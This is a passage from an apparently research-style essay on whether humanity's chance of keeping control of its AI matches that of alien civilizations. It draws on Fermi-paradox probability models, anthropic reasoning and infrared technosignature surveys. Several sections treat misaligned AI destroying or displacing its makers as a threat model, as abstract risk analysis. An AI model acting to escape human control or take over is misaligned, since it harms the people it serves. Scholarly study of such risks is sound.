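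His second support is selection. The people who matter most, in his view, are a civilization's "shapers", the smallest group whose characteristics would let us predict most of its effect on the universe. On Earth they might be the ten most influential people in AI, or the ten thousand most influential. He argues that shapers everywhere have come through a series of contests, each of which narrows the range of what they can be like:

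- Life based on carbon and water probably produces spacefaring civilizations fastest, and the fastest kind of life claims most of the resources.
- The first species on a planet to become intelligent enough takes over the best habitats and keeps others from following it.
- Regions with large populations and plentiful energy overtake other regions, and states that reward science and trade overtake other states.
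- Companies that sell digital products gather the money, skills and computing power to build advanced AI, and a few individuals gain influence over it.

Riché adds that some pressures on culture may be universal. Any society has to deal with free riders, and anyone who delegates work needs a way to trust whoever does it, so norms of fairness and honesty may be common. Civilizations that cooperate badly may also destroy themselves before they can expand.

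Some of the arguments from these contests are more convincing than others. Chemistry is the same everywhere, so the argument about carbon and water could apply to any planet. The argument about technology companies generalizes from one economy on one planet and assumes that AI elsewhere needs huge amounts of computing power, as it does here. The post presents only the case for similarity.

Riché also describes two ways the hypothesis could fail. First, we might know that humanity is abnormal in some specific respect and be confident about how that affects the long-term value of its future. Second, we might care only about our own precise values. In that case, if alien values are much more varied than human ones and we succeed in giving ours to our AI, we should expect our civilization to do better by our standards.

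### What carries over to AI transitions

Riché compares how much good civilizations produce, but civilizations that match on this measure can differ in how their AI transitions are likely to end. Suppose one civilization has an 80% chance of keeping control of its AI and would use it to do 50 points' worth of good, while another has a 40% chance and would do 100 points' worth. If losing control is worth nothing, both have an expected value of 40 points, but the second is three times as likely to lose control. Two civilizations could also have the same chance of keeping control and completely different ideas of what to do with it.

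The argument from ignorance carries over almost unchanged. If we cannot say how human traits affect the chance of keeping control, we should assign humanity the same chance as any other civilization. His first way for the hypothesis to fail also carries over, since a specific abnormality with a known effect would make humanity an exception. His second does not, because an AI that does exactly what its makers want is a success for them, even if we would consider what they want pointless.

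The argument from selection applies less well to AI transitions, because it concerns shapers in civilizations that become spacefaring. Riché says that several events could remove a civilization from this group, including a failed AI takeover, in which AI destroys its makers but is then unable or unwilling to expand. Such a disaster could help explain the silence. A forecaster estimating how often AI transitions end this way has to count the civilizations that failed, and those civilizations have been through fewer of the contests that are supposed to make shapers alike.

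A reader suggested to Riché that letting a misaligned AI loose was fairly similar to letting another civilization take over. His reply describes a more suitable class. He answered that humanity and alien civilizations are like random samples from all intelligent civilizations with the potential to expand, each with some chance of aligning its AI. A misaligned AI does not come from that class. The class therefore contains civilizations before their AI transitions, however those transitions turn out.

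Whether humanity is exchangeable with the other civilizations in that class depends on questions that *The Convergent Path to the Stars* leaves open. They include which traits of a civilization affect its technical ability to align AI, how rivalry between states affects the governance of superintelligence, and whether civilizations normally expand into space by building AI.

### When a difference should change the forecast

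Suppose we think 50% of civilizations lose control of their AI, and we then learn that humans have some unusual trait. This should change our forecast for humanity only if the trait affects the chance of losing control and we know in which direction.

Having five fingers on each hand fails at the first question. Now take a trait that changes the risk by 20 percentage points, although we have no idea which way. Humanity's risk is then either 70% or 30%. These are equally likely, so the estimate is still 50%. It moves only as we become more confident about the direction:

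| Confidence that the trait raises the risk | Estimated risk for humanity |
|---|---|
| 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 54% |
| 75% | 60% |
| 90% | 66% |
| 100% | 70% |

A longer list of differences doesn't help if we know nothing about their directions. Twenty unusual traits, each as likely to add a given amount to the risk as to subtract it, would also leave the estimate at 50%. (They could make other civilizations' results less informative about ours, but that affects how much we would learn from seeing those results.)

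To judge whether a trait makes humanity's risk higher or lower than that of other AI builders, we need to know both how the trait affects risk and how humans compare on it. Even if everyone agrees that recklessness makes disaster more likely, we can't use it to infer humanity's relative risk without knowing whether humans are more reckless than other builders of AI.

For the estimate to stay the same, the possible increases and decreases also have to balance. If a trait is as likely to double a 20% risk as to halve it, the estimate rises to 25%, because doubling adds 20 percentage points and halving removes only 10.

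This matters most when the starting figure is extreme. If 99.99% of civilizations failed, that figure already includes the effects of their own peculiarities, so an unexplained peculiarity of ours is a reason for hope only if we have grounds to think it matters more than theirs did. This is easy to miss because no trait could add 20 percentage points to humanity's risk, while one might subtract 20, which can make any difference we don't understand look like good news.

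### Training methods

Engineers make today's leading AI systems by using large numbers of specialized chips to train neural networks, first on an enormous amount of human writing and then on tasks and feedback. An alien species would have none of our data and might not have our kind of hardware or our learning algorithms.

How humans build AI is some evidence about how alien civilizations build it. Finnveden (2019), in *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox*, argues that because life here emerged through RNA, it probably often emerges through RNA elsewhere. The existence of a country named Egypt is also technically evidence that other civilizations have one, but the idea was so improbable to begin with that it remains improbable. Neural networks that learn from records are probably less likely to recur elsewhere than RNA, but more likely than a country named Egypt. Learning from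 examples is a very general way to produce skill, but the particular network designs that humans use may be accidents of our history.

Alien AI would learn alien concepts from alien records, just as ours learns human concepts from human records, so its lack of human data matters less than it might seem. Whether the AI learns what its makers want could affect how well they control it, and that depends on how much their records reveal about them. A species that communicated by scent and left few lasting records might have to train AI mostly by trial and error in simulated worlds. Its AI would know less about its makers' wishes, which seems dangerous, but it would also have seen fewer examples of lying and manipulation. The difference in training data is therefore probably relevant, but without evidence such as measured differences between AI systems on Earth, it is unclear whether it would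 make control easier or harder.

The effect of different hardware is equally hard to predict. Slower or scarcer computers would delay advanced AI, and its makers might use the extra time to test each system carefully. But they might also use that time to invent much better algorithms, and then a modest improvement in their computers could suddenly produce AI far more capable than anything they had tested.

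Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, compared the minds produced by two learning algorithms, evolution and gradient descent. Gradient descent is the usual way of training a neural network, by making many small adjustments that each reduce its errors. In a 2022 essay, Soares wrote that he expects an evolved alien to share more of our values than a misaligned AI would. But he does not think engineers could make AI safe by copying evolution. He expects that AIs living together in a big pen and rewarded for multiplying would still kill their makers, because most such attempts would fail to reproduce whatever in evolution made some animals kind.

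If Soares is right, a species that breeds its AI is in about as much danger as one that trains it, so the choice between these methods isn't relevant to whether humanity is typical. He puts more weight on whether the makers understand how their AI reasons. That would be relevant, because more understanding would presumably lower the risk. Humans only partly understand their AI systems, but nobody knows whether other species typically understand theirs better.

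### Values

Several writers have asked whether humans have better values than other intelligent species. Tomasik (2011) argues in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* that humans are probably more empathetic than the average civilization, and gives two reasons. Humans seem much more empathetic than the average animal on Earth, partly because of parental instincts and trade. We also tend to agree with the morals of our own society, because we grew up with them and our biology inclines us towards them.

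The second reason applies to every species. An alien philosopher would also prefer her own society's morals, and she and we cannot both be right that our own species is the kinder one. Tomasik himself qualifies the first reason by noting that any technologically advanced civilization may need some of the same instincts and habits. Humans should therefore be compared with other such civilizations, just as a professional basketball player is far taller than most people but may be of average height for the league.

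DiGiovanni (2021), whom Riché quotes, finds evidence about humans on both sides. Over time, people have extended moral concern from their tribes to other humans and partly to animals. But they have committed genocides and rapidly expanded factory farming, and they are unusually prone to planned aggression for primates. DiGiovanni does not expect a reliable answer, because we have only one example of a species that might colonize space.

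Finnveden also calls the relative value of human and alien civilizations "very unclear". Moral anti-realists, who deny that there are moral truths independent of anyone's attitudes, have a reason to prefer human civilization because other humans are more likely to share their values. But different species' goals might converge to some degree. Like Tomasik's second reason, the anti-realist's reason depends on who is judging and is not evidence about which species is better at controlling AI.

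Even if humans were exceptionally kind, their kindness would shape the future only if they or an AI that shared it stayed in charge. Tomasik illustrates this with invented numbers. In his example, space colonization causes 0.5 units of suffering if human values direct it and 1 unit if a random alien civilization carries it out. But there is a 50% chance that a rogue AI or evolutionary pressure displaces human values, which would raise the human figure to 1 unit as well. The expected suffering from human colonization is therefore 0.75 units, which halves humanity's advantage.

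In an extension of this calculation, Tomasik assumes, without giving an argument, that aliens are as likely as humans to develop rogue AI. He can still think humans are kinder than average, because greater kindness doesn't have to make them better at keeping control of AI.

Kindness could still affect the chance of losing control of AI. Kind builders might be more careful not to endanger everyone else, but they might also feel sorry for their AI and lift its restrictions too early. Planned aggression seems more clearly harmful, because rivals who fear an attack have a reason to hurry and to turn AI into weapons. But DiGiovanni compares humans with other primates, none of which is building AI, so the comparison doesn't show whether humans are more aggressive than other species that build AI.

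### Institutions

A stronger argument for treating humanity as an exception is that its institutions are unusually bad at handling AI. Soares guesses that one in three technologically advanced alien species accidentally destroys itself with misaligned AI. He is much more pessimistic about humans. He thinks they are racing to build AI, which will spread easily because it is software, and that they have no plan for making it safe.

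Soares thinks that a fair number of alien species are smarter than humans, think more coherently or coordinate better by the time they reach our level of technology. A species with a hive mind, for example, would have no rivals to beat and so no need to rush. He says he has little argument for his figure of one in three beyond a sense that alignment is "hard but not that hard", and he presents all his numbers as rough guesses.

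If only a third of species fail in this way, AI is far too weak to be a Great Filter. Soares instead explains the silence by distance, and expects the nearest aliens to be more than 100 million light-years away. He bases his forecast for humanity on what he sees people doing on Earth, not on aliens. If he is right about that, humanity is in serious danger whether or not other species do better.

Coordination does well on the test. It is relevant, because builders who are racing have less time to check their work. Its direction is fairly clear too, though a species that never disagreed might also have nobody to point out its mistakes. What we lack is any measurement of where humans stand. Suppose that species as badly coordinated as humans lose control of their AI 90% of the time, and that better coordinated species lose control 10% of the time (both figures are invented):

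| Species as badly coordinated as humans | Species that lose control |
|---|---|
| 10% | 18% |
| 29% | 33% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 74% |

With these figures, Soares's estimate of one in three is right if about three species in ten are as badly coordinated as we are. Humanity would then be a clear exception, with nearly three times the average risk. If eight in ten are that badly coordinated, humanity's risk is still 90%, but not far above the average.

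Humanity's behavior is some evidence for the higher proportions, because unless we have separate evidence about other species, bad behavior by humans should make us expect worse from them. Finnveden argues that our many wars make it more likely that other intelligent species also go to war. Soares similarly says he would be inclined to put the share of species that destroy themselves below a third if the one evolved species we have seen did not seem so determined to destroy itself.

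*The Convergent Path to the Stars* also gives a reason to think that other builders of AI resemble us. If the first species barely capable of building a civilization takes over its planet, most civilizations will come from such species, and few will be much smarter than humans when they reach our level of technology. And if advanced AI comes from competition between states and companies, most of its builders will have rivals and a reason to hurry.

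This argument works better for intelligence than for coordination. A species needs enough intelligence to build a civilization and may start as soon as it has it. But it could become extremely cooperative long before then, for reasons unconnected with technology, as ants have without becoming intelligent. Cooperation also does not have to come from kindness. In a passage that Riché quotes, Simon Knutsson suggests that any species able to colonize space must be good at cooperating, and Tomasik replies that it might manage this through authoritarian rule or strong loyalty within groups.

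Humans, the species now building advanced AI on Earth, often quarrel among themselves. This is a sample of one, but it makes hive minds somewhat less likely to be the usual builders of AI. We cannot infer from it whether humans are worse coordinated than most species that get this far, which Soares would have to show to establish that humanity is an exception.

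## Probability models of what other civilizations' failures imply for us

If humanity is exchangeable with other civilizations that build AI, their failures should lower our expectations for ourselves. The size of the drop depends on a few assumptions, which are easy to compare in a small invented example.

Suppose that 100 civilizations went through an AI transition before us and none of them visibly expanded. What is the chance that we will? "Success" here means only visible expansion, so a misaligned AI that spread across the galaxy would count as a success and a contented society that stayed home would count as a failure.

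### One rate for everyone

We start by assuming that every transition has the same chance of success. Nobody knows this rate, so we need a prior, the probabilities we give to its possible values before we look at any results. A uniform prior treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, which puts our own chance of success at 50%.

Each possible rate makes 100 failures in a row more or less likely. At a rate of 1%, the probability is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. At 5% it is 0.6%, and at 50% it is less than one in 10³⁰. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior weight on each rate by this probability and then rescales the weights to add up to one. Nearly all the weight ends up on rates of a few percent or less. If s is the rate, our chance is the average of what remains:

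∫ s(1 − s)¹⁰⁰ ds ÷ ∫ (1 − s)¹⁰⁰ ds = 1/102

That is just under 1%. The general formula, which goes back to Pierre-Simon Laplace, is (k + 1)/(n + 2) after k successes in n trials. Verendel and Häggström also model the silence as a long series of yes-or-no trials that share one rate and all came out "no", but their trials are planets instead of civilizations.

A uniform prior gives very little weight to tiny success rates. Under a log-uniform prior, each power of ten is equally likely, so a rate between 10⁻⁵⁰ and 10⁻⁴⁹ is as probable as one between 10% and 100%. If the possible rates run from 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to 1, our chance of success starts at 0.43% and falls to about one in 23,000 after the 100 failures. The failures lower our chance under either prior, but the final figure depends heavily on the prior.

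### A separate rate for every civilization

Our chance of success is still 1/102 if each civilization has its own success rate instead of a shared one. Separate rates may be more realistic, since civilizations could differ in so many ways. A hive mind might have a 90% chance of success and a planet of feuding states a 2% chance. We don't know the average of these rates across all civilizations, so we give it the same uniform prior that the shared rate had.

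The answer stays the same because each civilization supplies only one result. Imagine one population in which every civilization has a 1% chance of success, and another in which one civilization in a hundred is certain to succeed and the rest are certain to fail. A civilization picked at random from either population has a 1% chance of success, so both produce 100 failures in a row with a probability of 37%. The next civilization also has a 1% chance in both cases if we know nothing special about it. We could tell a bag of fair coins from a mixture of two-headed and two-tailed ones by flipping each coin several times, but we see the equivalent of only one flip per civilization.

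So other civilizations' records are still relevant to our forecast even if each transition depends on its own particulars. That assumption is the model with separate rates, which gives the same forecast as a shared rate. The forecast would change only if we had evidence about whether our own rate was high or low.

A critic could make a stronger claim, that our rate may have nothing to do with theirs at all. Suppose there is an even chance of this, and that if our rate is unrelated it could be anything from 0 to 100%, with a mean of one half. The failures cannot tell us whether we are unrelated, because 100 other civilizations are just as likely to fail either way. Our chance is then

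½ × ½ + ½ × 1/102 ≈ 25%

Nearly all of that 25% comes from the first term, which doesn't depend on observations of other civilizations. This term is the probability that our success rate is unrelated to theirs, multiplied by our chance of success if it is unrelated, which we have to estimate from other evidence about our prospects. If we think it only 10% likely that our rate is unrelated, the answer drops to about 6%. If we keep the even chance that it is unrelated but put our chance of success in that case at only 10%, the answer drops to about 5%.

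### When we don't know how many came before

All of these figures assume that the 100 earlier transitions happened. We have detected no other civilizations and do not know whether any came before us. Suppose we start with even odds that there were either no earlier transitions or 100, and go back to one shared rate with a uniform prior.

If there were no earlier transitions, the sky was bound to be silent. If there were 100, the probability that all of them failed is only 1/101, because most of the success rates we thought possible would have produced at least one expansion. Silence shifts the odds to 101 to 1 in favor of no earlier transitions. Our own chance of success is then 101/102 × ½ + 1/102 × 1/102, or 49.5%, barely below the 50% we started with.

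The result depends on how seriously we took the possibility of being first:

| Probability of no earlier transitions, before looking | After seeing silence | Our chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 49.5% |
| 10% | 92% | 46% |
| 1% | 50.5% | 26% |
| 0.1% | 9% | 5.5% |
| 0% | 0% | 1% |

Only someone who was nearly certain that other civilizations came before us has to draw a grim conclusion about our future from an empty sky. Scott Alexander makes a similar point in *SSC Journal Club* with a coin toss. If God made 10 billion alien civilizations on heads and none on tails, the average is 5 billion, but an empty sky should puzzle nobody, because the coin must have come up tails.

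The same arithmetic applies if we are sure there were 100 earlier transitions but think there is a 10% chance that astronomers would have missed every expansion. Our chance is then 46%, as in the second row. Under a uniform prior, 100 failures out of 100 are so improbable that even a modest chance of having missed the expansions better explains why we see none.

### What the uncertainty about life does to the forecast

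Sandberg and colleagues did a far more detailed version of this calculation, using a range for each term of the Drake equation instead of choosing between 0 and 100. Most of their ranges are modest. The number of stars formed each year, for example, varies over two powers of ten. But their estimate of how often life begins on a suitable planet has a standard deviation of 50 powers of ten. They justify this width by noting that nobody knows how large a volume of suitable chemicals life needed or how fast the crucial reactions ran, and that the chance of assembling a long molecule at random falls exponentially with its length. They placed the middle of the range at one origin of life per planet, which they consider optimistic about alien life.

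The resulting average is 27 million detectable civilizations in our galaxy, while the median is 0.32. A few very crowded possibilities account for the high average, as heads does in the coin toss. Their probabilities that we are alone were:

| | Before considering the silence | After |
|---|---|---|
| Alone in our galaxy | 52% | 53% to 99.6% |
| Alone in the observable universe | 38% | 39% to 85% |

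The low figures are based only on the failure to find signals from nearby stars, and the high ones on the absence of any settlement of our galaxy. Prior probabilities like these of being alone put us near the top of the earlier table, where silence is weak evidence about our own chance.

Sandberg and colleagues also checked which terms' estimates changed after accounting for the silence. The median estimate for the fraction of planets with life fell by a factor of between 7 and about 10³⁷, depending on the evidence used, while the median estimate for a civilization's lifetime fell by a factor of about 2 at most. When evidence rules out high values of a product, estimates of its most uncertain terms can fall the most. The settlement result is weaker than it looks, however, because its formula uses the rate at which civilizations appear. Lifetime cancels out of that rate, so the calculation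 could not have shown lifetimes getting shorter.

The paper gives two conditions under which its conclusion, that silence tells us little about our future, would change. One is that our uncertainty about the steps behind us spans less than about seven powers of ten. The other is that the fraction of civilizations that become detectable is extremely uncertain. The paper lets that fraction vary only between 1% and 100%. Anyone who thinks advanced AI might stop practically every civilization from expanding would reject that range as too narrow, since they would say the fraction could be 10⁻¹⁰ or lower. The argument therefore works well against someone with ordinary doubts about the future, but it partly assumes that no extreme late filter was plausible to begin with.

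An early filter would not make us safe either, as Sandberg and colleagues note. The worked example gives a figure as high as 49.5% only because it starts at 50%. If evidence from Earth had persuaded us that our chance was 10%, learning that we were probably first would have left it at about 10%.

A newer model suggests another reason that silence is unsurprising. Spahn and Teufl (2026), in *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox*, estimate the probability that humanity would have received a signal from another civilization since the space age began. Across a wide range of assumptions, all with plenty of habitable planets, the median probability is below 42%. It falls below 6% if life usually needs about 4.5 billion years to reach space, as it did here. In that case, the median probability of silence is above 94%, so observing it should barely change anyone's views about other civilizations. But the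 model only covers signals, so it applies better to civilizations that stay at home and transmit than to ones that spread across galaxies.

### Whether our existence is evidence

In the calculations so far, our own existence has counted for nothing. We compared a world with 0 earlier transitions and a world with 100 as if we were equally likely to turn up in either. Philosophers disagree about whether that is right, and the two best-known rules for dealing with it are:

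- the **self-sampling assumption** mentioned earlier, which treats us as a random member of our reference class in the actual world;
- the **self-indication assumption**, on which a world is more probable in proportion to how many observers it contains who could be us.

An example by the philosophers John Leslie and Nick Bostrom, retold in Xu's *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument*, shows the difference. God tosses a fair coin. On heads he creates 10 people in numbered rooms, and on tails 1,000. You wake up in one of the rooms. Under self-indication, tails is 100 times as likely as heads, because there are 100 times as many rooms you could wake up in. Under self-sampling, the two are still equally likely. Then you learn that your room is one of the first ten. Only 1% of the people in the tails world would find this, so both rules shift the odds by a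 factor of 100 towards heads. The odds are then even under self-indication, while self-sampling gives heads a probability of about 99%.

Katja Grace applied these rules to the Great Filter in *Anthropic reasoning in the great filter* (2010), arguing that self-indication makes a late filter much more likely than we would otherwise think. Many planets reach our stage if the filter is late, but few do if it is early, so a world with a late filter contains many more observers like us. On self-indication, our existence means we are probably in a world with many such observers, and we can infer from the silence that hardly any of them got further.

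Hanson's post *Very Bad News* explains a diagram of three possible worlds with three planets each. The filter acts before life in one world, before intelligence in another and before space colonization in the third. A newly intelligent species could find itself on any of five planets across the three worlds, and three of those planets are in the world with the late filter. That world's probability therefore rises from one third to three fifths.

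With realistic numbers of planets, the shift from self-indication is very large. Grace wrote, in a passage that Xu quotes, that it would make us fairly confident of a large future filter even if we had thought there was only a one-in-a-billion chance that half the filter was ahead. Suppose there are 10²² planets and the whole filter amounts to 22 powers of ten. If one power of ten lies ahead of us, about 10 planets reach our stage. If eleven lie ahead, about 10¹¹ do. Self-indication multiplies the odds on the second possibility by the ratio of these numbers, 10¹⁰, which turns odds of a billion to one against into ten to one in favor.

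### Counting the civilizations that see a silent sky

To apply self-indication to the worked example, we have to drop the assumption that we know our place in line. Compare a world that only ever contains one civilization with a world in which 101 arise one after another, and give them even prior odds. As before, there is one shared success rate with a uniform prior. Later civilizations still arise after an earlier one has expanded, but they see it in the sky. (Expansion might instead prevent later observers from arising at all, which changes the count.)

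We see a silent sky, so only civilizations that also see one could be us:

| Place in the sequence | Chance of seeing a silent sky | Chance of success, given that it does |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 100% | 50% |
| 2nd | 50% | 33% |
| 3rd | 33% | 25% |
| 10th | 10% | 9% |
| 101st | 1% | 1% |

The first civilization is bound to see silence, the second sees it if the first failed, and so on. The expected number that see a silent sky in the longer history is 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … + 1/101, or about 5.2. On average 0.99 of those go on to succeed. The world with a single civilization contributes one observer of silence and half a success. Self-indication weights the two worlds by these counts, so our chance is

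(0.5 + 0.99) ÷ (1 + 5.2) ≈ 24%

This is roughly half of the 49.5% we got when we didn't count our existence as evidence, but far above 1/102. The probability of the longer history has risen from 50% to 84%. That history is less frightening than it sounds, because many of the civilizations in it that see silence are among the first few, with at most two failures before them.

The same model also shows where the strength of Grace's argument comes from. If we replace the 101 civilizations with 10 billion, the expected number that see silence rises only to about 24, because somebody usually expands early. Our chance is then about 6%. But if we also allow a one-in-a-million chance that nobody in the crowded world ever expands, our chance falls to about one in 7,000. All 10 billion civilizations would see a silent sky in that case, so this possibility contributes an expected 10,000 observers like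 us, against about 25 from everything else. Under self-indication, a theory in which almost everyone fails can dominate the forecast even if we initially considered it very unlikely.

Self-sampling gives different answers. If the reference class is all civilizations, each history is weighted by the fraction of them that see a silent sky, which is 100% in the short history and averages only about 5% in the long one. This implies that we are probably alone and that our chance of success is 48.5%. If the class includes only civilizations that see silence, the fraction is 100% in both histories and our chance rises to 57%. When the first civilization in a history expands, it is the only member of this class, so the success rate for that history is 100%.

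Grace accepts that self-sampling depends on the reference class in this way. In *Anthropic principles agree on bigger future filters*, she explains that it can also predict disaster if the class includes our descendants. Suppose we have an even chance of success, and that success would multiply the number of people who ever live by a thousand. If we succeed, we are among the first thousandth of all people, where a random person is unlikely to be. Self-sampling therefore cuts our chance of success from 50% to 0.1%, without using any observations of the sky. This is the doomsday argument. Self-indication blocks it by giving the world with a thousand times as many people a thousand times the weight, which cancels the reduction. *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* argues that every alternative to self-indication leads to the doomsday argument and to stranger conclusions.

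Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, try to remove the dependence on the reference class. Their rule multiplies the probability that somebody with exactly our memories exists by the probability that we would be that person out of everyone in the class. They argue that any class at least as broad as the question then gives the same conclusion, and that a narrower class gives wrong answers. In the worked example, their rule gives 48.5% with all civilizations in the class, and they would presumably reject the 57%.

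By their rule, our existence rules out a given chance of observers arising only if that chance is so low that the universe would probably have contained none. So if we see no other civilizations, an early filter remains entirely possible.

### How far to trust self-indication

The usual objection to self-indication is Bostrom's story of the presumptuous philosopher. Physicists have narrowed the options to two theories, one implying a trillion trillion observers in the universe and the other a trillion times more. They are about to run an experiment to decide between them when a philosopher tells them it is unnecessary, because the second theory is already a trillion times more likely. Brewer and colleagues show that a close relative of self-indication has the same fault in astrobiology. Starting from log-uniform priors, someone locked in a cell who had never seen the sky could conclude from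 her existence alone, with 99.9% confidence, that life arises on more than one in a thousand suitable planets.

Anyone who accepts self-indication still has to explain why a crowded universe looks empty. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) calls this a version of the Fermi paradox driven by self-indication and observes that supporters of self-indication need something that suppresses the number of observers. A late filter is one possible explanation, but there are others.

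Armstrong replied to Grace in *SIA won't doom you* that life might start late everywhere, so that the galaxy is now full of civilizations at about our stage and none has had time to expand. This scenario is improbable, but self-indication raises its probability too, and it contains no filter. Armstrong also showed that the result depends on the prior. He took two worlds with early filters and two with late ones, and in each pair one world had twice as many civilizations like ours as the other. If all four are equally likely beforehand, self-indication doubles the relative weight of the more populous world in each pair and leaves the odds between early and late filters at 50–50.

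Grace replied that this works only because Armstrong made some of the early-filter worlds larger to compensate. For worlds of any given size, a late filter leaves more civilizations at our stage. Her reply seems right, since we have no reason to expect bigger universes to have earlier filters. Armstrong himself expected the argument to survive in a weaker form and slightly raise the estimated chance of doom.

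In *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations*, Olson and Ord (2021) calculate the size of the effect in a model that includes both time and space. They assume that the number of civilizations at our stage could be almost anything, with every power of ten equally likely, and that a fraction q of them expand and fill the space where others could have arisen. Under the self-indication assumption, we should then divide the prior probability of each value of q by q and rescale so that the probabilities sum to 1. If we initially thought q was equally likely to be one half or one in a thousand, the odds become 500 to 1 in favor of one in a thousand.

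In their model, a survey for expanding civilizations does not change this estimate any further, whether or not it finds any. A survey only bears on how many civilizations expand, which is q multiplied by the number at our stage. Since the number at our stage could be almost anything, a low q with many civilizations fits the survey as well as a high q with few. If humanity itself began expanding, that would exactly cancel the pessimistic shift, but as they point out, the news would come too late to guide us.

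Olson and Ord add that if q is the product of several independent hazards that every civilization must pass, self-indication makes each hazard look worse. AI counts as one of these hazards only to the extent that it stops a civilization from expanding. A reader of Grace's post therefore concluded that, under self-indication, AI should worry us less relative to other risks than it otherwise would.

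The most damaging objection may be that self-indication, applied consistently, does not favor a late filter. Xu, who wrote his article from interviews with the researcher Carl Shulman, argues that a civilization that has spread between galaxies could run computer simulations of earlier times. Even a small share of its resources might produce a trillion times as many simulated people in our apparent situation as could ever live on the planets of civilizations that have not expanded. Self-indication favors worlds with the most observers like us, so it would favor worlds in which civilizations do expand and we are inside one of their simulations. Even a small chance that simulated people would be conscious would give the simulations most of the weight. Xu does not endorse self-indication, and argues only that anyone who trusts it enough to fear a late filter should accept this conclusion too.

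### Three priors and the meaning of life elsewhere

The choice between these rules would matter less if better data could settle the question. Verendel and Häggström asked what one possible discovery, primitive life on another planet, should do to our estimate of q. They split the chance that a planet produces a civilization like ours into r, the chance that primitive life begins there, and s, the chance that such life leads to a civilization. Silence then means that N trials, each with success rate rsq, have all failed. Finding primitive life is a success in a single trial with rate r. They compared three priors:

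- r, s and q are independent, and each is uniform between 0 and 1;
- they are independent, and each is log-uniform between 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and 1;
- they are all equal to one another, and their common value is log-uniform over the same range.

With 10²² planets, the expected value of q comes out roughly as follows:

| Prior | After silence | After silence and a discovery of primitive life |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, uniform | 3.8% | 2.0% |
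| Independent, log-uniform | 0.42% | 0.35% |
| Equal, log-uniform | 1 in 5 billion | 1 in 43 million |

Under the two independent priors, the discovery is bad news for the same reason Bostrom hoped Mars was sterile. Discovering another civilization at our stage would have a much stronger effect, because it would raise both r and s, leaving only q to explain the silence.

The correlated prior, which suits universes where complexity arises easily or with difficulty at every level, reverses the conclusion because it treats all three chances as one unknown number. Finding life is evidence that this number is higher, so it also raises q. Given the silence, however, the product of the three equal chances can be at most about 10⁻²², so each can be at most about one in 20 million. Someone with this prior should welcome the discovery of life but would still expect humanity to fail.

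Verendel and Häggström consider perfect correlation too extreme to be a good choice, but they prove that the reversal still holds if we mix in a small amount of the uniform prior, so that every combination of r, s and q is possible. They also warn that most sciences have either independent evidence for the prior or enough data to outweigh it, and that the study of the Fermi paradox has neither.

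## What astronomical searches reveal about AI transitions elsewhere

The probability models treated silence as a single fact, that nobody has visibly expanded. Each actual search covers only certain stars or galaxies and one kind of signal above a minimum strength, so it could have detected some outcomes of an AI transition but not others. Astronomers now have good evidence that civilizations using a large share of their galaxy's starlight are uncommon, but they would probably miss a copy of today's Earth even around the nearest stars. They also couldn't tell from heat or radio waves whether a civilization was run by the species that built it or by a misaligned AI.

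### Waste heat from whole galaxies

Any machine that does work gives off heat. In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson pointed out that a civilization using much of a star's light would have to release that energy as infrared radiation. A swarm of solar collectors would therefore dim the star and add an infrared glow. This happens regardless of who uses the energy or why, so waste heat is a good sign of expansion by either an AI or the species that built it. If a tenth of a galaxy's stars had such swarms, the galaxy's color could change noticeably.

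Huang, Tao and Zhang (2026), in *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies*, used data from WISE, a NASA infrared space telescope, to set an upper limit on the waste heat from each of 19,617 galaxies. They counted all of a galaxy's light at the longer infrared wavelengths, plus a margin for error, as possible waste heat, without trying to separate out the light from stars and dust. For collectors near room temperature (300 kelvin), half of the limits were below 1.8% of the starlight of a galaxy like the Milky Way.

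Huang and colleagues used a standard rule to turn these ceilings into a limit on how common such civilizations are. If a fraction f of galaxies contain one, the chance that a survey of N galaxies finds none is about e^(−Nf), which falls to 5% when Nf is 3. So if a survey finds none, f is below 3/N with 95% confidence. They conclude that at most 0.016% of galaxies, or about one in 6,200, could be turning 21% of a Milky Way's starlight into heat at 300 kelvin.

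That conclusion is stronger than the method supports. The rule applies only if the survey would have counted a galaxy full of waste heat as a detection. Instead, the survey would have given it a high ceiling, and the calculation includes only galaxies whose ceilings are below the threshold. About 5% of the sample, nearly 1,000 galaxies, have ceilings above it. Most are probably ordinary dusty galaxies, but the survey cannot show that. It also excluded galaxies whose colors suggested an active black hole or intense star formation, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a heavily industrialized galaxy would have similar colors.

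A smaller survey, led by Olivia Curtis, is better at telling collectors from dust. It is the fifth paper in the series that Wright and colleagues began in 2014. Her team modeled the light of 129 galaxies in 24 wavelength bands, from the ultraviolet to the mid-infrared. Dust and collectors both glow in the infrared, but the team could use the ultraviolet and visible light to estimate how much of that glow should come from stars and dust. To measure their sensitivity, they added artificial waste heat to each galaxy's data, up to 50% of its starlight, and checked how often the model detected it. In elliptical galaxies, which have little dust, the model detected half of the artificial signals when the collectors took 4–5% of the starlight. In spiral galaxies like ours, the collectors had to take about 20% for the same detection rate.

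The real data contained no such signal. The sample had 129 galaxies, so fewer than 2.6% of galaxies have collectors at 300 kelvin taking a quarter of the starlight, and fewer than 14.6% have collectors taking a twentieth. These limits are much looser than one in 6,200, but the team had shown that it could recognize such a signal. An earlier paper in the series, *The Reddest Extended Sources in WISE* (Griffith et al., 2015), covered about 100,000 sources but relied on color alone, so it could set limits only on civilizations that used at least half of their galaxy's starlight. Even then, about 50 unusually red galaxies remained to be explained.

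Both 2026 surveys would miss settlers who used 1% of a spiral galaxy's light. Curtis's limits also apply only to collectors warmer than 100 kelvin, because colder ones radiate mostly at longer wavelengths. Light from a typical galaxy in Huang's sample left about 270 million years ago, so we could not yet see any expansion that began there since then.

### Radio signals from nearby stars

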